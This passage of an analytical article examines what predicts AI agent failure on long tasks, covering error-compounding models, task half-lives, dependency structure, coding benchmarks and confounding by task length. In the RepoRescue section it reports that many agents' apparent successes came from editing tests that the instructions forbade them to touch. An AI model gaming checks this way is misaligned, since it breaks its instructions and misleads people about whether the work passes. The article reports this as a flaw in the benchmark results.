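The formula assumes that any error makes the task fail. Under that assumption, an agent that makes an error on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task (0.99^100). If the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing the same task rises to 90% (0.999^100).

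Grouping a task's steps into larger subtasks doesn't change its predicted success rate, as long as the success rates used for the subtasks change to match. If 100 steps each have a success rate of 0.99, the rate for the whole task is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Grouping the steps into ten equal subtasks gives each a success rate of 0.99^10, or about 0.904, and 0.904^10 is also about 0.37. A count of subtasks therefore predicts little without a success rate for subtasks of that size.

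If ten required steps each succeed independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them succeed is about 0.35, whether they form a chain or run in parallel. Depth can matter only if the steps' outcomes are not independent. In a chain, a wrong result spreads to later steps, so an agent that discovers the mistake late has more to redo. The agent's context (all the text the model is working from) may also fill up as the chain gets longer, making each new step harder.

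Parallel branches fill up the context just as much as sequential steps if one agent works through them in a single session. The theoretical model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) attributes the advantage of parallel work to giving each branch a fresh context. A single agent could get the same benefit by clearing its context between branches.

If step failures are not independent, the success rates of the steps only loosely constrain the success rate of the task. With ten required steps that each fail on 10% of tasks, 90% of tasks succeed if the steps all fail on the same tasks, but none succeeds if no two steps fail on the same task, because every task then has exactly one failure. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gives reasons to expect deviations from the independence estimate in both directions. Errors may cluster on the same hard cases, which would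 raise task success, but passing work between steps may add failures, which would lower it.

### A half-life for agents

One way to avoid drawing the graph is to use minutes of human time in place of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the agent's 50% time horizon h is its half-life:

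P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord reasoned that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the task. If so, the model's good fit to METR's data suggested that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The model implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. The logistic curve with METR's average slope gives a ratio of a fifth. For an agent with a four-hour horizon, the curves compare as follows.

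| Task length | Constant failure rate | Logistic, average slope | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 23% | 20% |

The last column uses a Weibull curve that Hamilton (2026) fitted to METR's results. It replaces t/h in Ord's formula with (t/h)^k. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9 and people at about 0.37. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A logistic curve fits about equally well, so it's unclear from the data which curve to use for very short or very long tasks.

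The inference that agents become less likely to fail as they go on has a flaw, which Ord had raised in a footnote to the first paper. An agent could have a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Then 27% of its attempts would fail in the first hour, but only 7% of those that survive four hours would fail in the fifth, because nearly all the survivors would be on the easier tasks.

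*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such a mixture can produce any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR's average curve meets that condition, so it is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise during a task.

Repeated runs of the same task help because they show how much tasks of equal length differ. Zhao used METR's repeated runs this way and found no evidence of a falling rate, and for several of the strongest models the estimates pointed to a rising one. But this interpretation assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Testing this assumption requires an experiment that lengthens a task without changing its early steps.

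### Experiments that lengthen the task

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, it is given one word and adds that word's number to a running total. They first tested seven models, all answering without written reasoning. Most got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

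Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the attempts went on. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of the model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were still affected, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not. Self-conditioning can lower the success rate only if the agent could still have repaired its first mistake, since otherwise the attempt has already failed.

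Reasoning also made much longer tasks possible. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Under the p^n model, those lengths correspond to step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%. However, numbers can be added in any order, so a long sum doesn't need a deep chain of steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) uses the MD5 checksum, which does need a deep chain, and a model computed it through 196 dependent tool calls. An agent that never repaired a mistake would need a step accuracy of 99.65% to have an even chance of completing all 196 calls correctly.

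Zhao's experiment tests whether the early steps of a task stay equally hard when the task is longer. Each step multiplies the previous result by a number from one list and adds a number from another. The 48-step task begins with the same 24 steps as the 24-step task. Qwen3-8B got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 32 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

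The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, where they added only 144 tokens, and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. So p, the chance of getting a step right, depends on the length of the task as well as on the agent and the step.

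None of these experiments varies depth while keeping the number of steps fixed. *ArbiGraph* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) does so by linking 18 problems in three ways: as a single chain, as a "braid", and as a fan that branches out and comes back together. To get the right input for the next problem, the agent has to report the earlier answers that problem depends on. The score is determined by the last problem, which depends on all the others. The success rates for mathematics problems are below, alongside the rates predicted by multiplying the success rates on the separate problems.

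| Model | Predicted | Chain | Braid | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.7% | 31.3% | 34.3% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0% | 85.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 90.6% | 46.8% | 48.6% | 43.2% |

The chain is the deepest but was not consistently the hardest. When a second set of problems, on tracing Python code, was included, success on the braid and the fan differed from success on the chain by 1 to 5 points, which is within the margin of error. Depth could still have a small effect.

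All three models did worse than multiplying their accuracies on the individual problems predicts, by 11 to 45 percentage points on average. Errors carried forward from earlier problems explain little of this gap, because most failures began with a wrong solution to a problem whose input was correct. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on the first mathematics problem, which doesn't depend on any other, fell from 98.4% when the problem was given alone to 92.9% in the chain. The prompt listed all 18 problems from the start, so this drop may be the same effect of longer prompts that Zhao found.

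Depth may look more important in other benchmarks because their deeper tasks also have more steps. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), 24 models averaged 39% on tasks needing one or two tools, 23% on those needing three or four, and 13% on those needing five or more. *GraSP* (2026) attributes a similar pattern to depth. Organising an agent's work as a graph raised success by about 15 points on household tasks with four or more dependent subgoals and 9 points on two-step tasks. But the tasks with the larger gain have more subgoals as well as longer chains of dependent subgoals.

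Agents can also do much better on chains of subtasks than multiplying their success rates on single subtasks predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of requests to simulated web services. The models averaged 93% on single subtasks. Multiplying the rates predicts 41% success on chains of 20, but the models achieved 74%. The 74% excludes two families of chains, which included many that no model ever passed.

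Wan and colleagues suggest that models which handle the early parts of a simulated service tend to handle the later ones too. Their other explanation is that the grader checks only the final result and the earlier results that later work depends on. Successful runs on these 20-subtask chains typically made 14 tool calls, so the agents probably didn't need to complete every subtask. Golikov and colleagues' graphs, however, required every problem. A predictor based on the number of subtasks could therefore be too pessimistic about one benchmark and too optimistic about the other. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption rather than a confirmed law.

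### How often agents recover

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured recovery rates well below nine in ten. They found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on websites and desktop applications. The agents corrected 725 of these errors without help, usually within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. At those recovery rates, an agent with a 1% chance of error at each of 100 required steps would succeed 58% and 71% of the time, compared with 37% if it never recovered.

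Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they recovered from every error, but about as few when they recovered from some errors (18%) as when they recovered from none (21%). One uncorrected error is often enough to fail a task, as the p^n model assumes, though the 21% shows that some uncorrected errors are harmless. The comparison doesn't show how much recovery itself contributed, because agents may both recover more and succeed more on easier tasks.

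Agents are better at correcting mistakes they can see. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game, most agents eventually got past explicit error messages but overlooked details when nothing prompted them. Before a run, it may therefore be worth rating whether a mistake at each step would produce an error message, as well as counting the steps.

### When one stage decides the outcome

Wang and colleagues found that different agents tend to fail the same task at the same stages, which suggests that some steps are riskier than others. They had eight coding agents control simulated robots and divided 427 difficult tasks into stages. AI models then labelled where each failed attempt went wrong, choosing either an irreversible event, such as a fall, or the earliest mistake that the agent didn't correct.

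When two of the three strongest agents failed the same task using only the robot's sensors, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time on average. The rate expected by chance is 31%, after accounting for failures being more common at some points in a task than others. All eight agents failed a task in which the robot has to catch a ball in a cup twice, and seven of them failed at the second catch.

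A short task with one very hard stage can be harder than a long task without one. Ten stages with success rates of 95% each give a 60% chance of overall success, while two stages with success rates of 95% and 20% give 19%. Wan and colleagues' results suggest that this also applies outside robotics. In 169 of the 219 failures they analysed on the longest chains, everything was right except the final answer, and 167 of those failures came from two of the nine simulated services.

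In 65% of Wang and colleagues' tasks, agents failed most often at the first stage. This is partly because every attempt reaches that stage, but it still means that the number of later stages often had little chance to affect the result.

Letting GPT-6 Astra reset the simulation and return to saved states raised its success rate from 28% to 53%. Two-thirds of those successes came in an attempt that started from a saved state, so the agent could retry a hard stage without repeating the earlier ones. Robots normally can't undo a fall or a spill, but software agents can often undo their actions, so a hard stage may have less effect on whether they succeed.

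Using this in a forecast requires identifying the hard stage before the run. The type of stage gives some guidance. When agents had only the robot's sensors, they failed at 80% of the assembly stages they reached and at 35% of the stages that involved placing an object. But each type of stage occurs mostly with particular robots and in particular groups of tasks, so these rates may not hold for other robots or tasks.

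## Dependency structure as a predictor of failure

A task's dependency structure is the pattern of links between its parts. In one kind of link, shown by the arrows in a subtask graph, a step needs an earlier result. In another, two parts have to agree even though neither comes first, as when two files must use the same name for a function. These links can make a task harder without adding steps. Arranging four meetings that must not overlap takes as many steps as arranging four unrelated appointments, but it is harder because all six pairs of meetings have to be compatible and moving one meeting can make it clash with another.

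Wood's *Task complexity* (1986) describes a task by its products, the acts that make them and the information cues that guide those acts. It distinguishes three kinds of complexity, which *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) explains in plain terms. Component complexity is the number and variety of steps and information sources. Coordinative complexity concerns the relationships between the parts, and dynamic complexity arises when the world changes during the task. Coding benchmarks have little dynamic complexity because the repository changes only when the agent edits it.

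Researchers can count coordinative complexity, but they seldom do so for agent tasks. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which studies industrial tasks done by people, counts one link for each act that depends on another and gives links twice the weight of component complexity, as Wood suggested. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares tasks from 43 agent benchmarks but counts only steps, because the other two kinds of complexity are hard to estimate from benchmark descriptions. Most of the evidence on agents therefore comes from indirect measures, such as the number of files a fix changes.

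### How links can outgrow parts

A task with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If every pair of files must agree, five files have 10 constraints and ten files have 45. Suppose an agent satisfies each constraint with probability 0.97, independently of the others. Its chance of satisfying all of them is then 0.74 (0.97^10) for five files and 0.25 (0.97^45) for ten.

Some sets of files are linked less densely. If the other files only have to match one central file, n files have n − 1 links.

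| Files | Links to one central file | Chance of success | Links between all pairs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.89 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.76 | 45 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.56 | 190 | 0.003 |

Software dependencies are often closer to the central pattern, in which every part must match one shared item. Suppose a function is renamed and ten files, including the one that defines it, must use the new name. Any two files that match the definition also match each other, so the 45 pairs add no requirements beyond the nine links to the definition. The steep decline applies when each pair has its own requirement, as with the meetings that must not overlap. The calculation also assumes that the agent never notices a broken link, but a compiler or a test will often report one.

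Counting the parts wouldn't distinguish the two patterns. Neither would measuring decomposition depth, since the agent could edit all the files in any order. Golikov and colleagues found that the way 18 problems were linked made little difference, but this doesn't settle the question, because the links only passed answers forward and no two solutions had to be adjusted to fit each other.

### 45,769 coding tasks

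*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) is the largest test of such features. It used 45,769 coding tasks from 1,553 repositories, all attempted by one agent, the model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold. The agent averaged 4.8 runs per task, with up to 100 steps per run. It solved 49.8% of the tasks in every run and never solved 32.5%.

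Al-Haque and Johnson computed 54 features for each task. Thirteen describe the reference solution, including how many lines it changes and how many separate blocks of changed lines (hunks) it has. Another 14 describe the repository, such as its number of files and directories. The other 27 describe the wording of the task, such as its length and use of pronouns. Some of these wording features are labelled "coordinative complexity", but they measure sentence structure, not links between parts of the work.

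The researchers trained predictors on four-fifths of the tasks and tested them on the remaining 9,154. The best, which combine hundreds of decision trees, predicted whether at least one run would succeed with an AUC of 0.863. Logistic regression, which adds up one weighted term per feature much as COCOMO II does after taking logarithms, reached only 0.750. A feature's effect therefore seems to depend on the values of other features, or to change abruptly at some level. The table shows how well each group of features did.

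| Features used | Number | AUC | Variation in success rate explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 13 | 0.846 | 37.5% |
| Repository | 14 | 0.839 | 35.0% |
| Wording | 27 | 0.599 | 2.5% |
| Reference solution and repository | 27 | 0.861 | 40.1% |
| Repository and wording | 41 | 0.839 | 36.1% |
| All | 54 | 0.863 | 40.6% |

Three features of the reference solution influenced the predictions most: the number of deleted lines, the number of hunks and the average gap between hunks. High values of all three lowered the predicted chance of success. The number of top-level folders in the repository came next. The predictor gave its lowest chance of success, 1.3%, to a task with a moderate-sized fix but many top-level folders in its repository. It gave its highest, 99.7%, to a task with two edits close together.

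Wording seemed to matter more for tasks of medium difficulty. A wording feature was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70% of tasks with predictions near the average, but for only 7% of the 10% of tasks with the lowest predictions. This may be partly an artefact, because a prediction ends up near the average when the other features have little effect or cancel out.

### What the predictor may have learned

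Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, so the same repository can appear in both the training and the test data. This overlap is common because repositories average about 29 tasks each. The repository features can then identify individual repositories. If the agent solves nearly every training task from a repository with 214 files and nine top-level folders, the predictor can assign a high chance of success to test tasks with the same numbers without having learned anything about repository size. Holding out whole repositories would show how much of the 0.839 remains without this overlap.

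The tasks also come from two collections. About four-fifths are from SWE-smith, which Zhang and colleagues class as synthetic, and the rest are from SWE-rebench. If the agent does better on one collection, any feature that differs between the two will appear to predict difficulty.

The features of the reference solution are less likely to identify a repository, but they can't be used for a live bug, which has no reference solution yet. The repository and the wording can be used, and together they reach 0.839, no better than the repository alone. The overlap is therefore most likely to inflate the figure that is most relevant to live bugs.

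It's also unclear how well these features measure dependencies. Renaming a function in ten places produces ten hunks but takes only one decision, while a fix with only two hunks may have each one depend on a subtle assumption about the other. A fix with many hunks also usually involves more work as well as more dependencies, so its difficulty could come from either.

### Fixes that spread across files

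Zhang and colleagues tested OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on recent bugs and compared success rates with the size of the reference solution. The decline in success with larger solutions is striking, but the results have the same ambiguity.

| Reference solution | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One file, fewer than five changed lines | 48% |
| Three or more files, or more than 100 changed lines | below 10% |
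| Seven or more files | 0% |

Seven files form 21 pairs, so links between files could explain the decline, but editing seven files also takes longer than editing one. The agent dates from early 2025, and current agents would probably do better on every row.

Success rates also fell as repository size increased. They were often above 20% in repositories with fewer than 100 files and 20,000 lines, and rarely above 5% in those with more than 500 files. But the projects that also appear in the original SWE-bench average 744 files, compared with 383 for the others, and the agent solved a slightly larger share of their bugs. The agent's familiarity with these projects may have made up for their size, or size may matter less than the overall trend suggests.

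Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a measure built on pairs of edits. Hunk divergence compares every two hunks in a fix by their wording, their code structure and whether they are in the same file. For a fix with n hunks,

divergence = ln(n) × (average difference between two hunks)

If the average difference between hunks stays the same, going from five hunks to ten raises the divergence by 43%, while the number of pairs rises from 10 to 45. Divergence therefore grows far more slowly than the number of possible links. It also measures how different the edits are, and two very different edits may not depend on each other.

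Nashid and colleagues ran four agents on 404 bugs whose fixes had at least two hunks. Accuracy fell as the edits became more divergent and more scattered, and some bugs with highly divergent edits went unfixed by every agent even though the edits were close together. Accuracy also depended heavily on the agent. Qwen Code repaired 27% of the bugs and Claude Code 93%, so even a good measure of scatter would have had few Claude Code failures to predict.

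Their results also raise a doubt about using the reference solution at all. No agent edited every file in the reference solution for more than 75.3% of the bugs. Claude Code must therefore have passed the tests on at least 17% of the bugs without editing all of those files. A bug that the reference solution fixes across several files may have a more compact fix.

### Keeping a whole codebase consistent

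In *RepoRescue*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents make old Python projects work with Python 3.13 and current versions of their libraries. Each project had passed its own tests in its original environment and failed them in the new one. The researchers sorted the repairs into four levels by how much coordination each needed, instead of counting files.

At level 1, the agent replaces outdated syntax. At level 2, it adapts one file to a changed library. At level 3, the change spreads to other files or dependencies. Level 4 covers projects whose interacting components must be changed together. The table shows the share of projects at each level that passed their tests after the repair. GPT-5.2 ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and the other models in Anthropic's Claude Code.

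| Level | Projects | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60 | 85% | 78% | 90% | 78% | 72% |
| 3 | 38 | 74% | 66% | 92% | 79% | 61% |
| 4 | 14 | 100% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 0% |

Moving from one file to several made little difference. Three of the systems did somewhat worse at level 3 than at level 2, and the other two did slightly better. The large drop came at level 4, for every system except GPT-5.2.

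Flexx, a library for building user interfaces, is a level 4 example. Repairing it requires updating the loop that schedules its work, the layer that exchanges messages with the browser, and the bridge between its Python and JavaScript code. The Claude Code systems often made changes that were correct for one component but incompatible with the others. One repair broke the bridge, and another kept the bridge working but didn't update the scheduling loop. The agents could use the new library functions but failed to make the components work together.

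GPT-5.2's perfect score at level 4 is less impressive than it looks. Lin and colleagues assigned the levels by examining successful repairs, so a project that no system repaired has no level. Since the other systems repaired at most two of the 14 projects each, most of the repairs behind the level 4 labels must have been GPT-5.2's. Projects that needed as much coordination but that GPT-5.2 also failed to repair would be missing from the table. The pass rates also include repairs that edited the tests, even though the instructions forbade editing them. Between 38% and 53% of the Claude Code systems' apparent successes across the whole benchmark depended on such edits. Because the labels require a successful repair, nobody could use them to predict whether a new repair will succeed, although an engineer might estimate the level from the error messages.

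Inconsistency between parts is also a common cause of failure when a job spans several repositories. *CrossSWE* (2026) sorts failed runs on such jobs into five categories. For all five models tested, the most common was incompatible changes across repositories, which accounted for 44% of the GPT model's failures and 41% of the Claude model's. The tasks were chosen because they need joint changes, so the share would be lower on ordinary work.

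### Twelve small fixes that defeated every agent

A task can be hard for agents even when the fix is only a few lines in one file. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) collects one run by each of 19 agents on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 55 tasks that no agent solved, 12 have a reference solution that changes at most ten lines in a single file. Human reviewers had estimated that four of the 12 would take under 15 minutes and the other eight between 15 minutes and an hour.

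One of the 12 involves Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A Matplotlib figure stores its resolution in dots per inch. On a high-resolution screen, such as an M1 Mac's, the display code doubles this number and stores the original separately. When a user saves the figure with Python's pickle tool, the saving code writes the doubled number. On loading, the display code doubles it again, so a figure that began at 200 goes to 400, then 800, and so on with each save and load.

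The developers fixed the bug with three lines in the saving code that restore the original number before the figure is saved. The most successful agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but it tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files of display code.

This task is trivial by any count of edits, since the fix changes three lines in one hunk of one file. But the saving code depends on the display code, which the fix doesn't touch. The display code doubles the saved number, so the saving code must store the number before it is doubled. An engineer who reads only the changed lines would not see why they are needed.

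The other tasks followed a similar pattern. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the best agents located the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten. They attributed ten of the 12 failures to poor judgement about where in the program to intervene, or how widely. For example, an agent would change the code that used a wrong value, while the reference solution changed the code that produced it.

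The 12 unsolved tasks were also compared with 25 that every agent solved and whose fixes were similarly small. The fixes averaged 4.75 changed lines in the unsolved group and 3.76 in the solved group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only five of 90 features differed significantly at the 5% level, and four or five would be expected to do so by chance alone. The most convincing of the five is the number of tests that the fix had to turn from failing to passing, which averaged 2.42 for the unsolved tasks and 1.24 for the solved ones (p < 0.001). More tests may mean that a fix has to satisfy more conditions, but three of the 12 unsolved tasks had only one such test.

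Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that these cases invalidate earlier claims linking the complexity of a fix to difficulty, but their own counts suggest otherwise. Small single-file fixes make up 25 of the 29 tasks that every agent solved (86%), but only 12 of the 55 that no agent solved (22%). Fix size is a useful predictor that is sometimes badly wrong, as one would expect from an AUC of 0.846.

Some of the 12 tasks may also be unfair, like many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited. In one of the 12, a Django task, the agents seem to have followed the fix suggested in the bug report, but the developers had chosen a redesign, and hidden tests written for it could reject a reasonable answer. The Matplotlib failure is harder to explain as unfair, because a correct fix in the display code could perhaps also have removed the symptom described in the report, and the agent's edits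 did not remove it.

### Counting links outside the edited lines

A measure that flagged the Matplotlib task in advance would have to cover the code that the fix relies on as well as the code that it changes. One candidate is the call graph, a map of which functions call which others. *How Should Agents See Code?* (2026) reports that giving agents a call graph helped most when the function that needed changing called, or was called by, the one in the bug report. When the fault was in neighbouring code with no call to or from that function, the call graph could lead the agent to the wrong place. A call graph could also miss the link that matters in the Matplotlib task, which is a stored number shared by the display and saving code.

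Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, propose a broader graph, whose nodes are facts and whose links join facts that must stay consistent. A fact can be the name of a function, a setting, a rule in a written guide or what a test expects. Many of these links connect files that never import or call one another. For each edit, they define

coherence debt = number of required facts that are neither in the agent's context nor in the model's memory

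If an edit depends on eight facts, and the agent has just read five of them and the model can supply a sixth from memory, the debt is the number of facts still missing, which is two.

Their experiments suggest that models fail when the prompt lacks facts they need, and that the distance between a fact and the edit doesn't matter. They asked models to update code for four invented libraries, each with 12 requirements. Without the libraries' rules and source files, none of 154 attempts met a single requirement. With both in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine. In another test, a fact at the far end of a 128,000-character context was as useful as one next to the edit. If distance doesn't matter, scattered edits may predict failure mainly because a scattered fix relies on more facts that the agent has to find. In a few exploratory trials, dividing a tightly linked job among several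 agents lowered success, while dividing 12 unrelated fixes did no harm.

A predictor can't use coherence debt directly, because coherence debt depends on what the agent reads during the run and on what the model remembers. The facts that must agree could in principle be counted before the run, but a language model may not list them reliably. In *RepoReasoner* (2026), models had to name the chain of files that a test function runs through, and every model got the complete chain right less than 20% of the time.

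Links, like steps, are worth rating on whether a mistake in them would produce an error message. Lin and colleagues' tests on 122 Java projects give some support to this. All three systems tested repaired a larger share of the projects that failed to compile than of those that compiled but failed when run. GPT-5.2 repaired 87% of the first group and 66% of the second. One possible reason is that a compiler usually reports the line where two parts don't match, though the two groups may also differ in other ways.

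Even a complete list of facts might not have flagged the Matplotlib task. The best agent had found the right file and understood the doubling, so it probably had most of the relevant facts, but it still chose the wrong place for the fix. This kind of failure is common. In *How Should Agents See Code?*, incorrect edits to the correct files were the main cause of failure with every type of map. To rate a task for this risk, a rater would count the places in the program where a fix seems reasonable, and how many of those fixes would pass the tests. A benchmark designer who has the reference solution could attempt this. For a live bug, the rater would have to trace the fault from its symptom to its cause, which is most of the work of fixing it.

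## Whether other features help once task length is known

Tasks that are novel, have many steps or have tightly linked parts tend to take people longer. If agents fail more of these tasks, the only reason may be that longer tasks are harder. In that case, rating a task's novelty would not help a forecaster who already knows its length. Statisticians call this confounding. Length is related to both novelty and failure, so it can make the link between them look stronger than it is, or make one appear where none exists.

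The usual way to test whether a feature adds information beyond task length is to predict each task's success rate from length alone and then examine the residual, which is the observed rate minus the predicted one. If the feature does add information, tasks that have it will tend to have unusually high or low residuals. In this invented example, the predictions come from the time-horizon curve for an agent with a four-hour horizon.

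| Task | Length | Novel? | Predicted success | Observed success | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 minutes | no | 92% | 95% | +3 |
| B | 1 hour | no | 77% | 75% | −2 |
| C | 1 hour | yes | 77% | 70% | −7 |
| D | 4 hours | no | 50% | 55% | +5 |
| E | 4 hours | yes | 50% | 45% | −5 |
| F | 16 hours | yes | 23% | 20% | −3 |

The agent averages 75% on the familiar tasks and 45% on the novel ones, a gap of 30 points. But the novel tasks are longer, and length alone predicts averages of 73% and 50%. The average residuals are therefore +2 and −5 points, so novelty can explain only 7 of the 30 points beyond what length predicts.

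This method can underestimate a feature's effect. Researchers normally fit the curve to the same results they use to test the feature. If most of the long tasks are novel, the fitted curve falls more steeply, and part of the effect of novelty is counted as an effect of length. Fitting length and novelty together in one regression avoids that problem, but the estimates of their separate effects will be imprecise if the two nearly always occur together.

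### Code size and software faults

Software researchers met the same problem when they tried to predict which parts of a program would contain faults. In object-oriented programs, these parts are often classes, which bundle data with the functions that use it. By the late 1990s, several studies had found more faults in classes with complicated structures, but El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999) pointed out in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* that almost none of them had allowed for class length.

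They used an invented example to show how much this could matter. Of 110 classes with many links to other classes, 91 are faulty, compared with 19 of 110 classes with few links. But whether they have many links or few, 91% of large classes and 9% of small ones are faulty. The links appear to matter only because most of the heavily linked classes are large.

El Emam and colleagues then examined 174 classes from a telecommunications program written in C++. Users had run into faults in 70 of them. The table shows how much the odds of a fault multiply when a structural measure rises by one standard deviation, first with the measure alone in the regression and then with lines of code added.

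| Measure of a class | Correlation with size | Odds multiplier, alone | Odds multiplier, allowing for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, weighted by complexity | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Links to other classes | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Functions it contains or calls directly | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Functions added to those it inherits | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |

Each of the four measures predicted faults when used alone, but none did so significantly once the regression included size. The journal version of the paper appeared in 2001. Wilson (2011), in a review with the same title as the paper, notes that Herraiz and Hassan reached a similar conclusion in a larger study of open-source code, where complexity measures for C programs correlated so closely with the number of lines that they added no information.

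The original result is less decisive than it looks, because 174 classes are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of measures so closely related to it. For the weighted function count, the published coefficient and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 1.9 for the odds multiplier after allowing for size. That interval includes both 1, which means no effect, and 1.74, the multiplier before size was added, so the data are consistent with the measure having no effect of its own or its full original effect. El Emam and colleagues did not claim that structure never matters. When they reanalysed another team's data on 32 classes, several design measures still predicted the number of faults after they allowed for size.

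In *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, Evanco (2003) objected to treating size as a confounder. A confounder has to come causally before the feature whose effect it distorts, but developers can measure many structural features of a class at least as early as its size. Complicated structure might make a class longer, and the extra length might then lead to faults. In that case, controlling for size hides part of the real effect of structure.

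Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, tested for this indirect effect in 23 software systems. They argued that the statistical methods in earlier studies, including El Emam's, were poor at detecting it. Of seven structural measures, only links to other classes consistently had an indirect effect through class size. For the other six, the presence of this effect varied by system, so a finding from one system may not hold in others.

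Evanco's objection applies even more strongly to agent tasks, since extra steps make a task take people longer. Someone who wants to know why agents fail should therefore be careful about removing the effect of length. But a forecaster who already has the length only needs to know whether a feature improves the prediction, regardless of which causes which.

### METR's messiness scores

Kwa and colleagues tested whether agents do worse than task length predicts when a task is "messy" in the way real work often is. They chose 16 factors that they expected to affect agents' performance and to be more common in real work than in their own tasks. The grouping in this table is only for convenience.

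| Area | Factors |
|---|---|
| Mistakes and resources | a limited resource can run out; the starting state is hard to restore; a permanent mistake is fairly likely |
| Surroundings | conditions change on their own; the effects of the agent's actions are hard to identify; opponents exploit weak play; several things need coordinating in real time |
| Scoring | scoring is not fully automatic; the scoring rules are partly hidden; the task provides no way to check an answer; the result must also serve an unstated purpose |
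| The work | it comes from real life; it requires information the agent couldn't know in advance; it has an unusual constraint; the agent must modify itself or its tools; the agent must improve its general abilities |

Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent in the METR tasks that take people at least a minute. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

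Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than length predicted. A task that scores 6 would have a success rate about 32 points below that of an equally long task that scores 2. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not explain (R² = 0.251). The effect is substantial, but extending it to the research paper would be risky because the paper's score lies outside the range of the data.

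The gap in success rate between messy and tidy tasks stayed about the same as models improved. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025, though they started lower for messy tasks.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of factors probably exaggerates the effect of messiness. They chose features that seemed to make tasks hard for the models of the time, so the score may work less well for much older or newer models. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and errors in the recorded lengths could make messiness look more important than it is. If a messy task takes eight hours but METR lists it at four, agents will do worse than the curve predicts, and the shortfall will look like an effect of messiness. This could easily happen, because METR averages only the successful human attempts, and people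 may give up on messy tasks more often.

### Twenty-five factors and almost no signal

In June 2026 a researcher ran a broader test with METR's task data to explain why agents are much better at some tasks than at others of the same length. A popular theory was that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

The researcher put GPT-5.4 inside each task's environment, with the tools an agent would have, and asked it to rate the task instead of solving it. The model gave yes-or-no answers on about 25 factors.

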